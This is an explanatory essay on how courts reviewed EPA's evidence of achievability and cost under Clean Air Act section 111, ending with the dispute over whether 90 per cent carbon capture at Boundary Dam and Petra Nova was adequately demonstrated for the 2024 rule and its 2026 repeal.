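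EPA argued that the companies' silence should count against them. Wald was "candidly troubled" by this and wondered whether their data would have been unfavourable to them, but she still put the burden on EPA. Congress had told the agency to set achievable limits, and EPA's own documents had identified particle size as important. A drawback of the ruling is that companies, which usually know their plants better than a regulator does, may gain by keeping quiet. Requiring EPA to investigate every variable a company mentioned would make this problem worse, but Wald required EPA to respond here because its own evidence supported the companies' point.

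She criticised EPA more sharply for its handling of one of the failures. The agency left out the results from a kiln it called Plant A, saying that air was leaking into the kiln's fabric filter and that the filter was not typical. The industry pointed out that the oxygen reading behind this explanation was thermodynamically impossible. EPA conceded that the reading seemed to be wrong and gave no other reason, and when the industry retested the kiln with less leakage, emissions did not fall significantly. Plant A was one of only three tested kilns with fabric filters, the control that EPA expected about 80 per cent of new plants to choose. EPA could not call the plant badly controlled merely because it had missed the limit, since the agency could then make any limit look achievable by discarding the plants that failed.

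In a footnote, Wald wrote that plants must be able to meet a uniform limit under the "most adverse conditions which can reasonably be expected to recur". EPA can partly avoid this requirement. If a plant could comply by buying different stone, for example, the agency may count the expense as a cost of meeting the limit. It can also subdivide the industry. Wald noted that EPA had used similar discretion under the federal water pollution law to divide 300 pulp and paper mills into 16 subcategories and 66 smaller groups, but had set one limit for all lime kilns.

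Wald reconciled *National Lime* with the acid decision, in which the same court had accepted results from single plants. She explained that EPA may generalise from one plant when there is only one to test, or when it has shown that the plant is representative. Lime plants were numerous, the controls were widely used, and engineers had measured stack emissions for years, so EPA had little excuse for not knowing more. She did not require EPA to test every plant or to be 95 per cent certain of every fact. EPA could rely on an assumption in place of a test if it stated the assumption and gave a reason for not testing, and it could weigh the cost and delay of further tests against their value.

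### Beyond the long-run results

A year later Wald wrote the opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), which upheld limits that no scrubber of the relevant kind had met over a long period. EPA's 1979 rule required new power plants burning high-sulphur coal to remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide they would otherwise emit. EPA admitted that scrubbers alone would probably not achieve this. It reasoned that a good scrubber could remove a median of 92 per cent over the long run, and that washing the coal would make up for periods when the scrubber removed less.

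The evidence for 92 per cent was thin. EPA had based the rule on lime or limestone scrubbers, but had data on only two running on high-sulphur coal. The scrubber at the Conesville plant in Ohio achieved a median of 88.8 per cent, but the data covered only 15 per cent of a six-month trial because the equipment was malfunctioning for the rest. A small pilot scrubber at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Shawnee plant achieved 88.6 per cent. Scrubbers using more reactive chemicals had done better, with a median of 96.8 per cent over eight days at one plant in Pennsylvania, and scrubbers in Japan and the United States had exceeded 92 per cent on low-sulphur coal.

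EPA's lawyers described 92 per cent as an intermediate level among these results. The power companies replied that, by this logic, all baseball players could be expected to bat .350 in future because one star was batting .400 that September and another .302. Wald agreed that taking a middle figure between results from unlike systems proved nothing.

Wald upheld the figure on other evidence. Two engineering reports and an EPA background document explained in detail how specific changes in design and operation would improve a scrubber. In short trials, some of those changes, such as adding reactive chemicals to the lime, had pushed removal above 92 per cent. Nine of twelve equipment makers in a survey routinely guaranteed 90 per cent, and five of the nine sometimes guaranteed 95 per cent for short acceptance tests. Wald said that the makers' support would not have been decisive alone. She was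 right, since they stood to sell the scrubbers and their highest guarantees covered only brief tests. The engineering explanations mattered more because they gave reasons to predict 92 per cent removal from results just under 89 per cent.

The court was less willing to accept a technology whose tests covered only one kind of fuel. Dry scrubbers were expected to be cheaper than wet scrubbers, but all their trials had used coal with a high alkaline content, while half of the country's coal reserves were low in alkali. Wald described dry scrubbing as not yet adequately demonstrated. EPA could consider its potential when deciding how much to require of plants burning low-sulphur coal, but had to use evidence from wet scrubbers to prove that plants could comply.

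### Variation and averaging

A scrubber that removes 92 per cent in the long run will remove less on some days. In Wald's illustration, a scrubber with a median of 92 per cent will always meet a 90 per cent limit if its removal rate varies between 90 and 94 per cent, but will sometimes break it if the rate varies between 85 and 99 per cent.

Setting the limit at the average makes the problem worse. Suppose a scrubber removes 86, 88, 90, 92 or 94 per cent of the sulphur dioxide on any given day, each equally often, for an average of 90 per cent. If the law requires 90 per cent every day, the plant will break it on two days out of five, or about 146 days a year, with nothing wrong with the equipment. Judging the plant on its 30-day average does not help much by itself, because that average will still fall below 90 per cent almost half the time. But if the regulator also lowers the limit to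 89 per cent, the 30-day average will fall short only about 2 per cent of the time. The plant would still fail a daily test at that lower limit on two days in five.

EPA's rule combined a margin with averaging. Plants had to comply over a rolling 30-day average, recalculated daily. EPA estimated that a scrubber with a median removal rate of 92 per cent would keep this average at 86 to 89 per cent or better, depending on how steadily the power plant ran. After power companies pointed out that a scrubber's good and bad days tend to come in runs, which makes a 30-day average less steady than if each day were independent, EPA included this effect in its calculations.

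EPA used a single plant, Cane Run, to estimate how much scrubbers' performance varies. Judge Wald was sceptical at first, but EPA had collected data from many plants and explained why it set most of them aside: some burned low-sulphur coal, some used other chemicals, and some had malfunctioning scrubbers. Of the three that remained, Cane Run varied the most, and EPA used its worst figure rather than its average. The companies argued that another of the three, Bruce Mansfield, varied slightly more, but EPA showed that Bruce Mansfield varied less even with the data the companies wanted to add. EPA gave reasons here that the judges could check, whereas in the lime case it had dropped a plant because of a poor result and a faulty reading.

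Coal washing had to supply the remaining reduction. Government tests on 455 coal samples showed that washing removed 27 per cent of the sulphur on average. Coal that would produce 100 units of sulphur dioxide unwashed would therefore produce 73 after washing. The plant could emit 10, so the scrubber had to remove 63 of the 73, or just over 86 per cent, which was about the lowest 30-day average removal rate EPA expected. The companies objected that 27 per cent was an average and that some batches would fall short. Wald answered that EPA could base a limit on an average if plants could also use averages to comply. Under the rule, a plant received credit for the average effect of washing over a quarter, so one poor batch did not put it in breach.

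Nobody had produced data from a plant that used both washing and scrubbing to meet the limit. The court did not require any, because lower-sulphur coal is easier to scrub and the companies could not identify any problem caused by washing, even though about 40 per cent of the coal they burned was already washed.

### Large samples and useful ones

The same power plant rule cut the limit on dust and ash to 0.03 pounds per million British thermal units. EPA said plants could meet the limit with either precipitators or fabric filters, and Wald applied the *National Lime* test to each.

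EPA had results from 21 precipitators, nine of which met the limit. But it had complete data for only 12, and only two of those met it. EPA also did not report the ash's resistance to electric charge for the tested units, though it had named this as one of the main influences on performance. In a separate list of seven especially difficult cases, one precipitator succeeded. Wald held that these results did not show what the industry could achieve as a whole.

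The fabric filter tests covered only eight units, all of them small and six of them at industrial boilers rather than power stations. The court still found the tests sufficient, because 48 of the 50 test runs met the limit and EPA could explain why the results applied to larger plants. The filters are built from separate compartments, so a bigger plant uses more of the same compartments. One 350-megawatt power station already had 28 of them, each serving 12.5 megawatts, and was running within the limit despite some early trouble with the bags. Power companies had at least 26 filter-equipped units in operation and 28 more planned. The court upheld the rule on the evidence for filters alone, since one proven system is enough to support a limit.

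### Lignite and mercury in 2026

EPA recently used an argument about representative data to loosen a limit. In 2024 it had tightened the mercury limit for power plants that burn lignite, under section 112, the part of the Act on hazardous air pollutants. According to the American Public Power Association, that change lowered the limit from 4.0 to 1.2 pounds per trillion British thermal units, and the limit is now back to 4.0. EPA (2026) repealed the tighter limit in February, along with two other parts of the 2024 rule. The National Law Review reports that EPA said it had relied on insufficient data in 2024 and had not shown that plants could achieve 1.2 pounds across the broad range of boiler types and the highly variable composition of lignite.

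The objection closely resembles the lime makers' complaint about stone and coal. But it is EPA's conclusion about its own earlier work, not a court's finding, and section 112 has its own legal tests. EPA also gave other grounds for the wider repeal, including cost. Even if the data did not support a limit of 1.2 pounds for every boiler, they might have supported one below 4.0, or EPA might have been able to set separate limits for different boilers or fuels.

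### What EPA had to show

In the section 111 cases, the D.C. Circuit required EPA to:

- disclose its test data and methods in time for critics to examine them, and answer criticisms that could change the result;
- explain any important difference between its test conditions and the conditions under which plants must comply;
- identify the variables that matter, and explain why its results hold across their range;
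- give a reason other than a bad result for leaving out a plant that missed the limit;
- allow for ordinary variation, and for start-up, shutdown and breakdowns.

The court did not require EPA to:

- test every plant, or any fixed number of them;
- prove its facts with 95 per cent certainty;
- find a plant that already met the limit all the time;
- test every combination of controls together;
- rely on tests at all, if it had well-founded assumptions or engineering evidence and explained them.

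## How much cost did the courts allow?

The D.C. Circuit has let EPA impose substantial costs under section 111. In its main decisions on the subject, from 1973 to 1999, the court never set a ceiling in dollars or as a share of an industry's spending, and it never struck down a limit simply for being too expensive. But it expected EPA to estimate the costs and explain why they were reasonable. The court was stricter about pollution that the controls themselves might cause, and sent rules back when EPA had not considered it.

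### Cement and sulphuric acid

In the first cement case, EPA estimated that pollution controls would make up about 12 per cent of the total investment in a new wet-process plant producing 2.5 million barrels a year. Running them would account for about 7 per cent of the plant's operating costs if the kiln had a fabric filter, or 5 per cent if it had an electrostatic precipitator. The cement makers argued that EPA also had to put a value on the cleaner air and compare it with the cost.

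Leventhal declined to require this kind of cost-benefit analysis because Congress had given EPA only 90 days to turn a proposed limit into a final one, and because the benefit to the air was difficult, perhaps impossible, to quantify. These practical reasons do not imply that EPA would be wrong to compare costs with benefits if it could. EPA did not have to produce its own cost-benefit study, but it had to consider any that a commenter submitted.

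Leventhal was satisfied that EPA had considered the economic effects, largely because of a study the agency had commissioned. According to the study, cement makers could pass the cost on to customers without losing much business to steel, asphalt or aluminium, because demand for cement depends on construction and responds little to small price changes. Leventhal did not say in the opinion how much the price would rise.

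Ten weeks later, the acid makers asked for a cost-benefit comparison between EPA's sulphur dioxide limit and the weaker one they preferred. The judges in *Essex* refused, relying on Leventhal's reasons. They also said they had "no desire or special ability" to settle disputes between EPA and industry over what controls cost. They defined a demonstrated system to exclude controls that were "exorbitantly costly", but the opinion gives no cost figures for dual absorption or for scrubbers, so it is little help in deciding when a cost becomes exorbitant.

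The cement makers tried again in the D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Association v. Train* (1975). Their lawyer asked when, if ever, economic considerations could justify a limit weaker than the strictest one technology could achieve. The judges said they did not have to answer, but they accepted two restrictions EPA had placed on itself. EPA had said that an industry could not implement a limit that cost more than it "could bear and survive", and that the agency would not require a control whose cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in emissions. The court added no new cost figures and upheld the limit because the industry had not shown that it would be unable to adjust.

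EPA's two restrictions would rule out different controls. A rich industry could afford a control that removed almost no pollution, so only the comparison of cost with emissions would rule that control out. The survival requirement would rule out a control that was good value for the pollution it removed but would ruin a struggling industry. Both restrictions are vague. EPA did not say how many plants could close before an industry had failed to survive. It also called relating the costs of control to the benefits "a practical impossibility", which makes it hard to see how the agency would recognise a gross disproportion. It could divide the cost by the tons removed, but to judge the result it would need some idea of how much harm a ton does.

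### Ways of measuring cost

The cost of pollution-control equipment as a share of the plant's total cost shows how much extra money a company must raise before it can build. The cost per unit of electricity, or per ton of cement, shows how much the equipment could add to the product's price. EPA calculates this by adding up a year's loan repayments, fuel, chemicals and labour for the equipment and dividing the total by the plant's output. Dividing the same annual cost by the tons of pollution removed gives the average cost of removing a ton.

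These measures can favour different controls. Suppose a new power plant costs $1 billion without pollution controls and generates 4 million megawatt-hours a year at $60 each. Its owner could inject a chemical into the exhaust, install a scrubber, or install an upgraded one. The figures below are invented.

| | Chemical injection | Scrubber | Upgraded scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $20 million | $150 million | $160 million |
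| Annual cost, including loan repayments | $18 million | $27 million | $32 million |
| Pollution removed per year | 9,000 tons | 18,000 tons | 18,500 tons |
| Equipment as a share of the cost of the rest of the plant | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Cost per megawatt-hour | $4.50 | $6.75 | $8.00 |
| Cost per ton removed | $2,000 | $1,500 | about $1,730 |

Chemical injection is cheapest to build and adds least to the price of electricity, but the ordinary scrubber costs less per ton removed. The upgraded scrubber also costs less per ton than chemical injection, at an average of $1,730. But the upgrade itself costs $5 million a year and removes only 500 more tons, an incremental cost of $10,000 per ton. If EPA considers only the price of electricity, the upgrade looks cheap, because it adds only about 2 per cent. A regulator estimating the cost of an AI oversight method would have a similar choice of measures.

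### Can EPA choose a weaker limit because it is cheaper?

In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the court answered the cement makers' question about cost, this time in a challenge by an environmental group. EPA's 1979 power plant rule required plants to remove 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide, but let those burning cleaner coal remove as little as 70 per cent if their remaining emissions were low enough. The Sierra Club argued that EPA could consider cost only when choosing the best technology, and then had to require as much removal as that technology could achieve.

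The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because the cost of a technology depends on how much pollution it has to remove. A scrubber might be the best system at 85 per cent removal and a poor choice at 95 per cent. EPA could therefore identify the levels that demonstrated technology could achieve and choose the one that best balanced cost, energy and the environment. It could consider these effects regionally, nationally and over time, as well as at a single plant.

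EPA had used a computer model to compare its variable rule with a uniform requirement of 90 per cent. The table gives the model's forecasts for 1995, in 1978 dollars, assuming plants used wet scrubbers. The extra costs are relative to the previous rule.

| | Variable rule | Uniform 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra annual cost | $3.6 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Extra cost per ton of sulphur dioxide removed | $1,161 | $1,323 |
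| Extra capital spending, 1976–1995 | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Average monthly household electricity bill ($53.00 under the previous rule) | $54.30 | $54.50 |

The variable rule was cheaper on every measure except capital spending. EPA expected power companies to build more new coal plants under it, which would raise construction spending but save money on fuel and on running pollution controls. The model predicted the same national emissions, about 20.6 million tons, under both rules. EPA explained that strict limits make new plants more expensive, so companies keep older, dirtier plants running longer.

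The Sierra Club disputed the model's assumptions about oil prices and nuclear power. When EPA ran it again with higher oil prices and less nuclear power, the uniform rule produced 100,000 fewer tons of emissions than the variable one and cost $1.8 billion more. That is $18,000 for each additional ton avoided, many times the average cost under either rule. EPA kept the variable rule, and the court agreed that the new results did not support the uniform one.

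The judges were wary of the model, since small changes to its assumptions could drastically change the results. They accepted it because EPA had published the assumptions, admitted the uncertainties and answered objections. The court gave test data the same kind of review. Such a review can expose a badly explained estimate, but it is less likely to catch a well-explained one that turns out to be wrong. Costs can also fall after a rule takes effect.

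EPA also thought a 70 per cent minimum would encourage companies to develop dry scrubbers, which were not yet adequately demonstrated. If companies used dry scrubbers where it made economic sense, the modelled extra annual cost was $3.3 billion under the variable rule and $4.4 billion under the uniform one. The court found the evidence that 70 per cent was the right figure "less than overwhelming", and said it would have been reluctant to uphold the variable rule on that basis alone. But the results for wet scrubbers already justified the rule.

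In *Lignite* (1999), industry objected to the incremental cost of adding a catalyst. It argued that improved combustion controls could bring many boilers close to EPA's nitrogen oxide limits without one, so the catalyst would remove relatively little extra pollution at a much higher cost per ton. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limits because EPA had found that they would only modestly increase the cost of producing electricity in new boilers, and nobody had challenged that finding. The opinion does not give the size of the increase.

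This was a weak answer to the objection, because a small rise in the cost of electricity shows that the industry can afford the catalyst, not that the extra reduction is worth the money. The challengers were in effect raising the question of disproportion that EPA had accepted as relevant in 1975. The judges gave EPA great discretion in weighing incremental cost, though they did not say it was irrelevant. They said they would uphold EPA's choice unless the economic or environmental costs were "exorbitant". That word had been part of the definition of a demonstrated system in *Essex*, but here it described when a court would intervene.

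### Waste, water and energy

The original section 111 mentioned only "the cost of achieving such reduction", but Leventhal held that EPA also had to consider environmental damage from the controls, because a system could not be the "best" if it "did more damage to water than it prevented to air". Largely because of his decision, Congress added energy and non-air health and environmental effects to the section in 1977.

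Without a scrubber, a recycling acid plant typically released 50 to 100 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every ton of acid it made. A scrubber cut this to below 4 pounds but produced up to 52 pounds of liquid waste per ton of acid. A plant making 700 tons of acid a day could therefore have to dispose of more than 18 tons of waste daily. In its background document, EPA said little about disposal except that plant operators would have to consider how to do it.

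The judges thought some of these plants should perhaps have no emission controls. Recycling plants made up about a fifth of US acid plants, and all acid plants together produced only about 2 per cent of US sulphur dioxide. The judges left the decision to EPA but required it to consider the waste. They took the same approach to lime scrubbers at power plants. By EPA's own account, a plant burning coal with 3 per cent sulphur would produce about as much extra scrubber waste as ash.

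EPA did not need an elaborate study to meet this requirement. In the 1975 cement case, the industry argued that rain would wash pollutants out of the larger piles of dust that filters collected. EPA replied that this was a smaller problem than releasing the dust into the air, and the court accepted the answer because nothing in the record contradicted it.

By 1981 EPA was comparing side effects in numbers. Its model predicted that power plants would produce 50 million tons of scrubber sludge in 1995 under the variable rule and 55 million under the uniform one. It also predicted that plants would burn 200,000 fewer barrels of oil a day under the variable rule. The court added that the best system might depend on location. In its example, a control that removed 95 per cent of a pollutant but used a great deal of water might be best in the East, while one that removed 80 per cent might be better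 in the dry West.

### Costs that fall unevenly

A cost that an industry can bear may still close individual plants. The cement study predicted that some mills would shut, but described them as obsolete because they were expensive to run and polluted heavily. Leventhal did not regard these closures as a reason to reject the limit. The phrase "bear and survive" likewise referred to the industry as a whole, not to each company in it.

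Leventhal was more concerned that the limit might rule out a whole way of making cement. It was unclear whether wet-process kilns, or any kilns using precipitators, could meet it, and precipitators were cheaper than fabric filters. He told EPA to consider whether the limit would unduly reduce the supply of cement, including particular grades, cheap cement, or cement in particular areas. He also considered a comparison with industries making substitutes for cement relevant, because customers might switch to those products.

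Companies can also gain or lose from the units EPA uses for a limit. In the 1998 boiler rule, EPA limited utility boilers' emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity instead of per unit of heat from the fuel. Companies burning lignite complained that this penalised low-energy coal. The court replied that one could as easily say the old method penalised high-energy fuels.

A limit that applies only to new plants can also favour companies with old ones. Adler and Schwartz warn that these companies may keep old plants running well beyond their expected lives, an effect EPA had predicted with a model in 1979.

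### Did *Michigan v. EPA* change the test?

The Supreme Court was stricter about cost in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a case about mercury and other hazardous pollutants from power plants. Under section 112, EPA could regulate these emissions only if it found that doing so was "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding without considering cost, which it planned to consider when it set the limits. The justices held five to four, as SCOTUSblog reported, that EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that it would not be rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars' worth of benefits. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought EPA could reasonably base the first decision on other factors, such as the harm from the pollutants and the feasibility of controlling them, according to *Interpreting Appropriate and Necessary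 Reasonably Under the Clean Air Act*.

It is debatable whether this ruling makes cost review under section 111 stricter. Companies challenging an expensive control, such as carbon capture, can argue that an agency told to consider cost must also show that the benefits justify it. On this view, the D.C. Circuit's "exorbitant" test is too lenient, because a cost can be affordable and still far exceed the benefits.

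The opposing argument is that *Michigan* decided whether EPA had to consider cost at all, which Congress had already settled in section 111. Scalia relied on the breadth of the word "appropriate", which does not appear in the definition of a standard of performance. According to the law firm Crowell's *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*, the Court did not require any specific type of cost analysis. The firm also cites *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper* (2009), in which Scalia treated Congress's silence about cost in another environmental statute as leaving the choice to the agency.

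The narrower reading is more convincing. It fits the wording of section 111 and the Court's refusal to prescribe a method, and in February 2017 the Congressional Research Service still described the section 111 test as whether costs were "exorbitant". But Scalia's reasoning makes it harder for EPA to defend a limit merely by showing that an industry can afford it. If a challenger shows that a control would cost a great deal and remove very little pollution, EPA would be safer explaining why the reduction is worth the expense, as its 1975 promise about gross disproportion implied.

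## Has carbon capture been adequately demonstrated?

In 2024 EPA found that capturing 90 per cent of a power plant's carbon dioxide was adequately demonstrated, and in 2026 the agency found that it was not. The argument in both years was largely about two coal units, Boundary Dam in Canada and Petra Nova in Texas. The chemistry had worked at commercial size in both, but neither had captured 90 per cent of a whole unit's carbon dioxide year after year.

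Both plants use the same basic process. Cooled exhaust gas rises through a tower while a liquid solvent, usually an amine, trickles down and binds the carbon dioxide. Pumps move the solvent to a second vessel, where steam heats it until it releases almost pure carbon dioxide. The operator then compresses the gas and pipes it to deep porous rock for storage, or to an oil field, where it pushes out more oil and much of the gas stays underground. The steam and electricity normally come from the power plant, so it has less electricity to sell.

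### What the Supreme Court left of the word "system"

The Supreme Court rejected the Clean Power Plan in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, treated the required shift away from coal as an attempt to restructure the electricity industry, which EPA could not do without clear authority from Congress. EPA relied on the word "system", but Roberts wrote that the word was an "empty vessel" when taken out of context. He added that until 2015 EPA had always based its limits on measures that made the regulated plant itself run more cleanly. In a footnote, he also doubted that EPA could order coal plants to become gas plants.

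Carbon capture looks safe under this ruling because the equipment cleans the exhaust of the plant that installs it. Opponents of the 2024 rule still argued that it indirectly broke the same principle. As E&E News' *EPA's power plant repeal could leave some rules in place* reports, they read the Supreme Court as prohibiting standards that force a plant to switch fuels. They reasoned that an owner who cannot afford carbon capture must, in practice, burn gas or close.

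In July 2024, a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend that year's rule. The judges wrote that the case did not raise a major question under *West Virginia*, because EPA had claimed only the power to make regulated plants operate more cleanly. The order was preliminary, but the reasoning is sound. Any expensive limit will close some plants, and the court accepted closures in the cement cases. If a limit would close most of an industry, opponents have a stronger argument that it is too costly or unachievable than that it is not a "system".

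Transport and storage fit the ruling less neatly, though they do not turn carbon capture into a shift of generation. A plant's owner controls its scrubber, but complying through carbon capture may also depend on decisions by a pipeline company, a storage operator and the officials who license them.

### The rule of May 2024

The rule grouped coal units by how long their owners planned to run them, so that no owner had to buy capture equipment for a plant about to close. It grouped new gas turbines by how heavily they would run.

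| Type of unit | Basis of the limit | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|
| Existing coal unit that will run in 2039 or later | Capture of 90 per cent | 1 January 2032 |
| Existing coal unit closing before 2039 | Burning 40 per cent natural gas with the coal | 1 January 2030 |
| Existing coal unit closing before 2032 | Exempt | None |
| New gas turbine running above 40 per cent of capacity | Efficient design, then capture of 90 per cent | On starting up, then from 2032 |

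For the longest-lived coal units, EPA's *BSER At-A-Glance* (2024) gives the required cut in the emission rate as 88.4 per cent, slightly less than the 90 per cent capture rate. The cut is smaller because the capture process uses steam that would otherwise generate electricity. A unit that emits 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide while generating 1,000 megawatt-hours would emit 100 tons with capture. If the solvent took enough steam to reduce generation to about 862 megawatt-hours, the emission rate would fall from 1 ton per megawatt-hour to 0.116, a cut of 88.4 per cent.

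EPA defended the choice by dividing the system into capture, transport and storage and citing commercial experience with each. A chemical works at Trona, California, had captured carbon dioxide from coal boilers since 1978. The United States had more than 5,000 miles of carbon dioxide pipelines, most of them serving oil fields. At Sleipner, off Norway, a gas producer had injected about a million tonnes a year under the seabed since 1996. EPA's main example of the whole chain at a coal power plant was Boundary Dam, with Petra Nova and a smaller trial at Plant Barry in Alabama as supporting examples.

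EPA had less evidence for gas turbines than for coal plants. Gas turbine exhaust contains about a third as much carbon dioxide as coal exhaust, so the solvent has to treat more gas for every ton it collects. EPA's best example was a plant at Bellingham, Massachusetts, that captured 85 to 95 per cent of the carbon dioxide from a 40-megawatt share of a gas unit's exhaust between 1991 and 2005. For larger turbines, EPA relied on engineering studies and on similarities to carbon capture at coal plants. The D.C. Circuit had accepted that kind of extrapolation for catalysts in *Lignite*, but in that case EPA had a long run of data from similar boilers.

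The cost finding depended heavily on the 45Q tax credit, named after its section of the tax code. It pays $85 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a plant captures and stores, for twelve years. A large coal unit that captures 90 per cent of the 4 million tonnes it produces each year would collect about $306 million annually. After subtracting the credit, EPA concluded that capture cost no more than controls it had required before, such as sulphur dioxide scrubbers. It described the carbon controls as "proven and cost-effective". EPA told the public in *Carbon Pollution Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* (2024) that all long-term coal plants and new base load gas plants would control 90 per cent of their carbon pollution.

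### The record at Boundary Dam and Petra Nova

SaskPower, Saskatchewan's provincially owned electricity company, rebuilt Unit 3 at its Boundary Dam power station and started capturing the unit's carbon dioxide in October 2014. The unit burns lignite and supplies about 110 megawatts after powering the capture equipment. SaskPower designed the system to treat all the exhaust and remove 90 per cent of the carbon dioxide, or about a million tonnes a year.

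In the first year, fly ash fouled the equipment, the solvent broke down faster than expected, and the capture plant ran only about 40 per cent of the time. SaskPower fixed much of this, but the unit still lost several months of capture in 2021 after a compressor motor failed. Total capture passed 4 million tonnes in March 2021; at the design rate it would have exceeded 6 million. SaskPower has also often sent only part of the exhaust through the solvent, so the plant could remove close to 90 per cent of the carbon dioxide in the gas it treated but much less of what the unit produced. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group critical of carbon capture, put the overall capture rate through 2023 at about 57 per cent.

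Petra Nova is larger and had a better start. NRG Energy and the Japanese oil company JX Nippon built it beside Unit 8 of the W.A. Parish power station near Houston, and it began operating in January 2017. It treats a diverted share of the unit's exhaust, equal to the exhaust from a 240-megawatt plant. According to the Energy Department's final report on the project, the equipment captured 92.4 per cent of the carbon dioxide in that diverted share.

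Unit 8 is much bigger than 240 megawatts, so most of its exhaust went up the stack untreated. The US Energy Information Administration calculated that 90 per cent of the carbon dioxide in the slipstream was about 33 per cent of the unit's emissions. That figure slightly overstates the project's performance, because a separate gas-fired unit supplied the steam and power for capture, and its carbon dioxide was not captured.

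Reuters reported in 2020 that Petra Nova had been out of service on 367 days since 2017 and had captured 17 per cent less than planned. The capture equipment accounted for only a little more than a quarter of those days, and other causes included the gas-fired unit and the power station. The owners shut the project in May 2020, after a collapse in oil prices made the carbon dioxide less valuable to the oil field that used it. JX Nippon restarted it in September 2023.

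| | Boundary Dam Unit 3 | Petra Nova |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the treated stream | About 110 megawatts, the whole unit by design | 240 megawatts, from a much larger unit |
| Capture from treated gas | Close to 90 per cent at its best | 92.4 per cent |
| Share of the whole unit's emissions | About 57 per cent through 2023 | About 33 per cent by design |
| Cost | About C$1.5 billion, including rebuilding the power unit | About US$1 billion |
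| Government grant | C$240 million | About US$190 million |

Clean Air Task Force (2025), an environmental group that supports carbon capture, cited SaskPower's totals, the Energy Department's report and the Plant Barry trial in its case for the 2024 rule. Opponents cite much the same records. Both plants did well at capturing carbon dioxide from the gas they treated, which is the test of whether the solvent works. But a regulator estimating a plant's annual emissions needs the figure for the whole unit, including the days when capture was off.

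The gap between those figures does not prove that 90 per cent is out of reach. Petra Nova's owners treated a third of the exhaust because that was the project they wanted to finance, and a second and third set of equipment could treat the rest. Fabric filters are enlarged in the same way, by adding compartments, and in 1981 the D.C. Circuit accepted this as a reason to extrapolate to larger power stations. But the extra capture equipment would need steam and power, and all the sets would have to keep running at the same time.

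Outages are harder to dismiss. Suppose a plant must capture an average of 90 per cent of its carbon dioxide over a year, and its capture equipment is off for 5 per cent of the time the power unit runs. The equipment then has to capture almost 95 per cent the rest of the time. If it is off for 10 per cent of the time, it has to capture 100 per cent. An owner could avoid this by stopping the power unit whenever capture stops, which neither project had to do, but the plant would then generate no electricity during those outages.

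Engineers had some basis for predicting better results. In 2018 the International CCS Knowledge Centre, which SaskPower helped to found, studied how to fit capture to Shand, a larger coal unit nearby. Using lessons from Boundary Dam, its engineers estimated that the next plant would cost 67 per cent less to build per tonne captured. A judge who followed *Sierra Club v. Costle* would take such a study seriously if it tied each improvement to a known fault. However, the estimate is still a forecast from an organisation that wanted people to build capture plants, and SaskPower has not built the one at Shand.

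### When government money pays for the evidence

The Energy Policy Act of 2005, which funded demonstrations of cleaner coal technology, also limits how far EPA can rely on Petra Nova. Section 402(i) bars EPA from treating a technology or a level of emission reduction as adequately demonstrated under section 111 "solely by reason of the use of the technology" at facilities that received assistance under the Act. Petra Nova's grant came from one of the programmes this provision covers.

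Congress probably worried that a project with a large grant could show that equipment works without showing that anyone would pay for it without a grant. It probably also worried that a power company might refuse to host a demonstration if the demonstration's success could lead directly to a requirement for every plant the company owned.

EPA has long read "solely" as allowing it to use an assisted project alongside other evidence, as it did with Petra Nova in 2024. The restriction did not apply to Boundary Dam, because the Canadian government had subsidised it and the American law had not. Critics answered that if Petra Nova is excluded or given less weight, the case for 90 per cent capture at a coal power plant rests on one small foreign unit that had not sustained that rate.

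EPA's reading fits the text better than a complete ban on evidence from assisted projects would, since a complete ban would make the word "solely" redundant. But a court could still ask whether the other evidence contributes substantially to EPA's finding. If Boundary Dam supports the process but only Petra Nova supports 90 per cent capture over a long period, EPA is close to relying on the assisted project alone for the level of reduction, which the provision also mentions.

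The restriction does not apply to the 45Q tax credit, which Congress created in a different law in 2008, so EPA could count the credit when it estimated what capture would cost a plant.

### The June 2025 proposal

After the change of administration, EPA (2025) proposed two ways to end the rule. Its main proposal would have repealed every greenhouse gas limit for power plants because, it argued, their emissions do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution. The narrower alternative was to repeal, for technological reasons, only the limits for existing coal, oil and gas boilers and the limits based on 90 per cent capture.

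As part of the alternative, EPA offered a new reading of "adequately demonstrated". It argued that a technology is not demonstrated if it needs another eight-year review cycle or more of development. On this view, EPA should wait until such a technology is ready before writing it into the standard.

The proposal has some merit. Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and the D.C. Circuit has warned against "crystal ball" predictions. With a fixed cut-off, companies would also know how far ahead EPA may look. The words "has been" in "has been adequately demonstrated" fit a cautious reading, at least for the control system itself.

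The statute gives weak support for using the review cycle to decide how much future development "adequately demonstrated" allows. Congress wrote the phrase in 1970, when the Act had no regular review cycle. It introduced a four-year cycle in 1977 and lengthened it to eight years in 1990. If the cycle fixed the meaning of the phrase, the permitted amount of future development would have doubled in 1990, even though Congress did not change the definition. The review duty also applies to standards for new plants, while most of the 2024 dispute concerned existing ones. And the court had tied EPA's freedom to predict to the lead time of the particular rule, not to a single period for every industry.

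The cut-off also does not clearly exclude the 2024 limits. They were published in May 2024 with a deadline of January 2032, seven years and eight months later, which is just short of a full cycle. EPA would have to show that capture needed more development than that, or that the years before 2032 were for development rather than construction.

### Which reasons EPA kept in 2026

Administrator Lee Zeldin signed the final repeal on 14 September 2026. EPA adopted the narrower alternative and moved the broader argument into a new proposal. *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a report to Congress from its audit office, GAO, says the final rule rests on a re-evaluation of the best system of emission reduction for each group of plants. The repeal therefore still depended on the question Congress set in section 111.

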